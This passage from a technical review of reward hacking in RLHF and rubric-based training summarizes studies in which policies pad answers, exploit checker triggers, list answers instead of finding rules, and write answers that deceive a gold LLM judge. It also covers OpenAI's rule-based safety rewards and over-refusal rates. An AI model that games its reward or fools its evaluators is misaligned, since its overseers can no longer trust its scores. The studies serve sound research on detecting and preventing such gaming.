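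The method did not fix sycophancy, here a preference for answers that agree with the user. The test kept only questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. Agreement is a good sign only when the user is right, and this is another interaction that no fixed weight can capture.

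Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to writing style among the stubborn biases. They correlated each answer's reward with how much more probable the answer was under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. A policy could gain reward by imitating a favored model's style.

Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, and choosing the best of 64 answers applies much less optimization pressure than thousands of training updates. Their corrections may therefore work less well in training than in these tests. A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers may also learn to exploit a remaining bias, as happened when length penalties led to overconfidence.

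### How far the remedies go

Supporters of learned reward models can reply that few developers optimize against a fixed one without safeguards. One safeguard is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers after each round and use them to train a new reward model, so that its training data includes whatever the policy recently learned to exploit. In the apology example, annotators would see many apologies in the next round and reject them.

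Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds divide the distance d equally, the final gold score increases by

β × d × log k

Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each additional round helps less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β are constant across rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting the reward model over four rounds, using a gold model of seven billion parameters instead of people to label comparisons. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from its original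 version each round was also reliable, while policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score each answer. Suppose each of five reward models has a 20 percent chance of overrating a certain kind of answer. If their errors are independent and the developer uses the lowest of the five scores, the answer gets too high a score only when all five overrate it, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share biases, and so do LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

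The KL penalty is also a safeguard. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty can keep a policy from going far past the peak gold score, but it did not raise that peak.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the penalty also blocks useful changes because it restricts the probability of every token. They train a reward model to discard information that does not help predict people's choices. In this model's internal representation, hacked answers lie far from the answers the policy gave before training, so Miao and colleagues penalize that distance instead. Their policies won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than policies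 trained with a standard reward model. However, the training only discards information that is irrelevant to the recorded choices, so if annotators favored long answers, the reward model keeps information about length.

Stronger judges may be the most promising remedy, but their results are also the most troubling. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a language model with about 120 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its preferences. Policies quickly hacked the judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well even with the gold judge, which would normally count as success.

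They did so by writing answers that deceived the gold judge too. The same answers fooled the judges of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy won 89.6 percent of creative writing comparisons there. The usual warning sign of overoptimization, a proxy score that rises while the gold score falls, did not appear in this experiment. A developer who relies on one language model to check another may therefore need people, or a test that does not depend on a judge's opinion, to tell whether the answers have improved.

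## How rules fail under training

Training exploits flaws in crude scorers as readily as flaws in learned reward models. A rule can leave out a quality that people value, accept wrong answers that share some surface feature, or correct one fault and create another. Rubric scores also reflect the mistakes of the LLM judge that applies the rubric.

### When a rule leaves something out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed omission in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. A bonus for students' test scores, for example, gives teachers a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If an employer can't measure an important part of the job, a weak bonus on the measurable parts, or none at all, may work better than a strong one.

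Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied a similar argument to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. Beyond some point, raising a rewarded attribute requires taking resources from an unrewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which optimizing such a reward without limit makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

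A small example shows the pattern. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, and each one either names a new topic or explains the most important one. The first few sentences of each kind help the most, so let

quality = √(naming sentences) + √(explaining sentences)

A rule gives one point for each topic named and nothing for explanation.

| Naming sentences | Explaining sentences | Rule score | Quality |
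|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Quality rises at first because the original answer named too few topics. If training continues, the answer eventually gets the highest possible score but is worse than the original.

Rewarding explanation as well as naming may not be enough. If both kinds of sentence earn one point, every mix of ten sentences scores 10, and training doesn't favor any of them. If naming earns 1.1 points and explaining earns 1, ten naming sentences score highest again. Because of the flat maximum, a 10 percent error in a weight hardly matters when ranking a fixed set of answers, but here it determines which mix training ends at. A cap on the points for each attribute prevents this extreme. Most rubrics have such a cap, because a criterion earns no more points once an answer meets it.

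The argument also assumes that the attributes compete. If a correct final answer usually depends on sound reasoning, rewarding the answer improves the reasoning too. When attributes do compete, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the reward over time or making it account for the unmentioned attributes, for example by penalizing changes to them. A KL penalty is a rough version of the second remedy because it discourages changes that earn no reward. Stopping training early resembles Holmström and Milgrom's weak bonus. A learned reward model is another option, since annotators' choices can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list.

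Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested omission on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A model with four billion parameters had to explain the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and earlier violations. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out which features settled each decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites:

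true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it. An explanation that cites exactly those three has a true score of 1. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a precision of 0.375 and a true score of 0.55. The checker gives both full marks.

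The table shows the results of 150 training steps with different checkers. The model's true score before this training was 0.73. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards | Checker's own score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 |
| Tests only whether the cited features suffice | 0.67, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.99 |
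| Tests only recall | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Tests only whether the decision is right | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.35 |
| Uses a copy of the program with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.46 |
| LLM judge identifies the cited features | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two checkers that ignored precision. In the two runs with the first checker, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. On 96 new cases, the first checker's score was 0.94, while the true score was 0.67.

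The checker that tested only the decision gave nearly every answer the same score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading did about as much damage as padding, but a developer would have noticed the problem from the checker's low scores. The missing rule did little harm because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly.

The size of the damage is uncertain. In ten more runs with other software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker again produced worse explanations than exact training did, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of the difference, but none accounted for it.

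They recommend adding precision to such rewards, which repairs the omission directly. They also recommend testing a checker on explanations of known quality before training. In that test, the sufficiency checker preferred the worse explanation in 21 percent of pairs, and the decision-only checker did so in 50 percent. But for most open-ended requests, there is no exact score to test against.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

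A checker can measure the right thing and still make mistakes that a policy learns to cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes in a perfect checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained a separate policy with each version. The table gives the percentage of new problems each policy solved.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
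|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The Qwen policy scored only 3.4 points lower when the rule accepted a random half of wrong answers. It lost almost all the ability it had before training when the rule accepted every answer containing the word "python", although few of its wrong answers contained that word at first.

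The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem step by step, while the one that learned to write "python" produced something like computer code, followed by an invented output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to all the answers containing a phrase. They call this average the conditional advantage. When it is negative, answers with the phrase tend to be worse than other answers to the same question. They then trained 51 policies, each with a checker that wrongly accepted one three-token phrase. The table shows four of them.

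| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The harmful phrase was common and associated with wrong answers. It appears in the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. The less common phrase with a similar negative advantage did almost no damage, because correct answers usually lacked it and training made it rarer. Phrases associated with correct answers became more common, but the policies that used them still solved most problems.

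Policies are also less likely to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80 percent, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. This is probably because, at 50 percent, a wrong answer with the word earned only 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1.

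A checker that makes fewer errors can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted numbers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The second accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but trained worse policies, probably because it pushed all their answers the same way.

These planted errors are more extreme than many real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, in which wrongly accepted programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new tasks. The share of such programs did not grow over 800 steps. In Egashira and colleagues' own experiments, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error did no harm.

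Occasionally using a better checker can limit the damage. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step let policies that had leveled off keep improving. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the perfect checker at every second step, and the policies still mostly produced the trigger words alongside their correct answers. Researchers are also looking for protection that takes fewer resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes searching a checker for exploitable errors before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a correction from a sample of answers checked by humans or another trusted source.

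### Passing a logic test without finding the rule

A rule checker can have a serious loophole without any planted error. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic benchmark that describes trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the labels.

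To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and retested the answers. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a real rule, such as one about red cars. On the hardest 250 tasks, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model produced 184 answers that passed only the original check, while the full GPT-5 model produced one. Across 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty, GPT-5 mini took no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting but more than 80 at its highest.

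The models that the researchers believed had not been trained on checked answers did not take the shortcut. But neither did two of the three OLMo models that had been. The researchers could also only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence that the checker caused the problem. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original checker and one with the renamed test. With the original checker, the two scores began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed test, the gap stayed near zero.

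A better rule solved the problem without a learned scorer. Renaming works because the developer knows which changes should not affect a correct answer. A program can make fewer such changes automatically to a request for medical advice.

### Side effects of a length penalty

A developer may add a crude rule to correct a learned reward model's known bias. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score:

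reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used this reward to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

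Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. If training penalizes extra words, a policy can gain more by sounding sure, since reward models also tend to favor direct statements over hedged ones. Part of the effect may also have a simpler cause, since expressions of doubt take up words and a policy that writes less may leave them out.

The penalties were strong. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens means that an answer 100 tokens longer than another matches the shorter one's total score only when the model gives the longer answer a 98 percent chance of being preferred. At 8 points, it needs a chance of over 99.9 percent. A milder penalty might have smaller side effects.

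A benchmark of fixed answers would not reveal this problem, because the shift toward confidence appears only in the policy's new answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They advise developers to optimize at least two policies against a corrected reward, then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy.

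### When the judge marks a criterion wrongly

A rubric can fail in two ways. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that a bad answer scores high even when marked correctly. A better judge can fix only the first problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how much of the Qwen model's newly gained credit all three panel members rejected, criterion by criterion.

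With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. The weak judge's figures are much higher than its ordinary error rate. Only about 10 percent of its marks on the untrained model's medical answers were false positives.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but not the specific point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

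Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges look for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent. When the deletion removed only generic statements, they gave credit in 93 and 95 percent of cases, respectively. In one example, the criterion required asking where a patient lived, and the answer still got credit though it only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

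In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Their full method raised accuracy on a medical benchmark by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary rubric training. But it also revised the rubrics, changed the weights and added other rewards, so the lowest-score rule may account for only part of the gain.

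A policy starts exploiting some of a judge's weaknesses much sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for one of four features: particular words, a certain format, good wishes to the user, or self-praise. They tested each on instruction following and on health questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478.

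When exploitation began depended on whether good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. On instruction following, the odds of self-praise in successful answers were about half the odds in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. The self-praise bonus did more damage even though exploitation began later. The policy trained with it scored 23.7 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 27.3 percent with the bonus for words and 33.3 percent without a bonus.

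A developer can also stop training when the gains stop being real. One warning sign of this requires no outside judge. In the comparison of weak and strong judges, researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's own score kept rising until at or near the end.

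### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to reduce the reward for shortcuts. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria for a prompt. It scores all answers to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Dropout scales every answer's average lead over the others by the same factor, but it makes some leads more variable than others. Suppose answer A leads by 4 points because of one important criterion, and answer B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for A and 1 point for B. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion.

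The Qwen models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria used in training | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
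| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| All, with changing weights | 31.0 | 27.0 | not tested | not tested |

Dropout barely changed the best medical score, and its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with all the criteria and 16.4 points with half of them left out. Each setting had only one run, and one of the six combinations of model size and subject showed no gain with half the criteria left out.

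POW3R, the method in the last row, gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a prompt differ. It did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that it puts pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Suppose half the answers use a new shortcut to get credit for being "well organized." The marks on that criterion now vary as much as possible, so POW3R gives it more weight. Focal Reward, which moves weight toward unmet criteria, would instead give that criterion less weight as the shortcut spread.

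Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 percent of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises this to 50 percent, and improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects at every model size.

### When the list itself is at fault

Even a good judge cannot penalize a fault that the rubric ignores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a medical policy was trained with a strong judge. A panel of three models grading by the rubric rated its answers above the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4 percent.

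The researchers point to the rubrics' weighting. About 90 percent of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent was on avoiding faults or being correct. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of fault and correctness criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the problem.

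*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the failure to adding up the marks. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and had an LLM judge score it on two measures. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells a user to seek emergency care.

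Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case, the advice to call 911 appeared only after more than 2,000 characters. In another, a user wrote "My baby has a fever," and the policy's reply ran to almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice, name one more checklist item, and still receive a higher reward.

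The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a policy meets two easy criteria 90 percent of the time each and a critical one 20 percent of the time, all independently. Under an equal-weight sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward. If the answer must meet all three, the same improvement adds 0.081 for the critical criterion but only 0.018 for an easy one. ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

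| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so it matters how the marks are combined. A single overall grade did as well as ProRubric, which agrees with the earlier result from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

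No way of combining the marks restored appropriateness to its original level. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, which left nothing to add up, appropriateness was 36.9, still 17 points below the untrained model. Most of the remaining loss must therefore have another cause. Possible causes include gaps in the list of criteria and marking mistakes, since the judge used in training came from a more lenient model family than the one used for testing.

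The poor results of vetoes in the Focal Reward experiments suggested that strict grouping also has drawbacks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using a single group meant that in about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those sets.

### Which qualities fall

The clearest evidence on lost nuance comes from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel, which did not see the rubric, rated answers from this policy and the untrained model from 1 to 7.

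| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The drop in conciseness could partly reflect the panel's preference for short answers, but that preference would not explain the additional false claims.

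In *Rubric Dropout*, training on the full rubric harmed the policy's analysis and sensitivity to context more than its presentation. At step 600, leaving out half the criteria during training raised the share of science criteria met from 41.9 to 55.9 percent for those that required a comparison, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent for those that required an example. On medical questions, the share met rose from 31.3 to 44.0 percent for criteria about adapting to the user's situation and barely changed for those about communication. Late in training, the full-rubric policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

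These studies do not show whether a learned reward model would have preserved these qualities, because none was trained on the same prompts. The medical prompts were not the problem, since supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3.

The effect also varies by subject. With summed rubrics, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but suggest the policy may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

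## Replacing or anchoring a learned reward model with rules

Rules miss qualities that nobody listed, and learned reward models overrate some answers that are unlike their training data. Because the weaknesses differ, many developers use both, and then have to decide which one prevails when they disagree.

### One disagreement, settled in different ways

Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words. Answer A is clear and lively but has 140 words. Answer B is duller but keeps to the limit. A learned reward model scores A at 3.0 and B at 1.5, while a program that checks the word count scores A at 0 and B at 1.

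| Combination | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule replaces the reward model | 0 | 1 | B |
| Sum, with the rule worth 1 point | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |
| Sum, with the rule worth 2 points | 3.0 | 3.5 | B |
| Veto, with −5 for breaking the rule | −5 | 1.5 | B |

When the rule score and the learned score are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Even when the rule is worth 2 points, answer A would win if the reward model preferred it by more than 2. A veto, or gate, prevents this because the learned score counts only if the answer satisfies the rule.

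A veto suits a requirement that every answer must meet and that a program can check reliably. If the word counter has a bug and A really has 95 words, the veto gives the better answer the worst reward, while a sum that gives the rule a small weight still scores it higher. A veto also gives a 101-word answer the same reward as a 1,000-word one. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt fail, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

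Huang and colleagues built hybrid verifiers for mathematics that accept an answer if either the rule or the model accepts it. This makes sense when the rule rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects right ones.

A developer can also use the two scorers on different prompts, or add the learned reward only near the end of training. The two then never score the same answer, but they still train the same network, so improving it on one kind of prompt can make it worse on another.

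### Ranking by correctness first

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, give correctness the priority it has under a veto but still use the learned scores of wrong answers. Their method ranks all correct answers to a prompt above all wrong ones. Within each group, it orders answers by the score of a process reward model, a learned model that grades the steps of a solution. For G answers,

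advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

With six answers, the advantages from first to last place are 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2 and −2. In the paper's example, three answers are correct, but a wrong one has the highest learned score. It ranks fourth, behind the three correct answers, and gets −0.4, whereas ranking by the learned score alone would give it 2.

If learned scores run from 0 to 1, a weighted sum must give correctness more than half the weight to guarantee that every correct answer outscores every wrong one. With a correctness weight of 0.2, for example, a wrong answer with a learned score of 0.9 gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while a correct answer with a learned score of 0.3 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

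Pronesti and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess whether flaws in clinical trials could bias their results. Average accuracy was 54.7 percent with the learned score alone, 57.7 percent with correctness alone and 59.5 percent with G3PO. On medical questions, accuracy was 65.2 percent with G3PO and 62.7 percent with correctness alone.

G3PO also beat weighted sums of the same two rewards, with correctness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers credit this to G3PO putting correctness first, but the sum with a weight of 0.8 ranks the answers in the same order as G3PO. Any lead over that version must come from the gaps between the scores G3PO gives the answers, or from chance.

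If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the ranking depends only on the learned model, and the wrong answer it scores highest gets the full advantage of 2. An answer checker would leave the policy unchanged on that prompt. The learned model's signal could help a weak policy make partial progress, but it could also train the policy to make more convincing mistakes.

### Why the scales have to match

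When a reward is a sum of parts, multiplying one part by ten changes how much the policy learns from each, even though multiplying the whole reward by ten changes nothing under GRPO. Suppose a reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, and the share of rules each answer meets has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are independent, the rules account for 0.01 / 4.01, or about 0.25 percent, of the variance in the total, so the policy will learn almost nothing from them. Multiplying the share of rules met by ten raises its standard deviation to 1 and its contribution to the variance to 20 percent.

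A weight on the rules that works at first may not work later. As the policy learns to meet the rules, its answers differ less in how well they follow them, and the reward model gains influence. This is harmless if the rules only set a minimum standard, but it is a problem if they are supposed to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model.

Developers can instead standardize the parts before adding them, as Chang and colleagues did with BLEU and a reward model. Standardizing separately for each prompt keeps the parts equally influential, but it magnifies trivial differences when the answers are nearly tied on one part. It also doesn't guarantee that correct answers rank first.

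Even a reward that sums only two rules needs balancing. Ackermann and colleagues observed that a policy trained on a correctness reward plus a format reward can focus too much on the format.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI added rules to a reward model to control how a chatbot handles unsafe requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests. It could not distinguish a good refusal from a bad one. They built the rule-based part in five steps:

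1. They wrote a policy that matches each type of request with a response: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for users who may harm themselves, or a full answer.
2. They broke this policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user. Rules rank the combinations. For a request the chatbot should refuse, a short apology and a clear refusal rank above a refusal with a lecture, which ranks above an answer with forbidden content.
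3. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer. The researchers tuned its prompts by hand, using 518 answers they had labeled themselves.
4. For each of about 6,700 safety prompts, a language model wrote four answers of different quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The rules determined the correct ranking.
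5. The researchers fitted a small linear model with 18 to 23 inputs, depending on the type of response. The inputs were the probabilities from the third step and five broader categories derived from them, such as "ideal."

During training, the policy received

total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …

The weights are fitted, not equal. For each pair of answers, the fitting procedure applies a penalty of

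max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better one)

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a refusal with a lecture at 2.0 and a brief refusal at 1.5. The penalty disappears only when the rules favor the brief refusal by at least 1.5 points. Fitting therefore also matches the scale of the rules to that of the reward model, because the weights must be large enough to overcome the reward model's mistakes. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. But the rankings come from the written policy rather than people's choices, so the weights cannot reflect a preference that the policy leaves out.

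For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human feedback. Annotators familiar with the safety policy rated answers to the same kinds of safety prompts from 1 to 7, and the reward model learned from these ratings as well as from the helpfulness data. The table shows how the researchers themselves assessed the largest models' answers, without knowing which model had written each one. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

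| Training | No forbidden content | No refusal of harmless requests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules' lead over human feedback is clear, but their lead over helpfulness training is small enough to be due to chance. The combined score also treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally serious. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, 96.0 percent of answers from the policy trained with rules were free of forbidden content, compared with 99.8 percent for human feedback and 69.3 percent for helpfulness training. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might still choose human feedback.

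The human-feedback policy was also sensitive to gaps in its data. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The results in the table come from a version retrained with more of these examples. Rules avoid this problem by penalizing needless refusals directly.

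Experiments with a much smaller policy separate the effects of the rules, their weights and the reward model. The combined scores here come from automatic grading that uses the same propositions as the rules, so they may favor policies trained on the rules. The last column is the share of refusals that followed the ideal style.

| Reward on safety prompts | Combined score | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|
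| Helpfulness model alone, after fine-tuning on ideal answers | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules, fitted weights | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules, weights set by hand | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules, the same weights times ten | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Rules alone, fitted weights | 92.7 | 74.4% |
| Human-feedback model alone | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| Human-feedback model plus rules | 93.9 | 83.5% |

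The hand-set weights ran from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content. Their combined score was only a point below that of the fitted weights, a difference that could be due to chance. The scale mattered far more for style. With the smaller weights, the policy almost never refused in the ideal way, and multiplying them by ten raised the share of ideal refusals to 67.5 percent.

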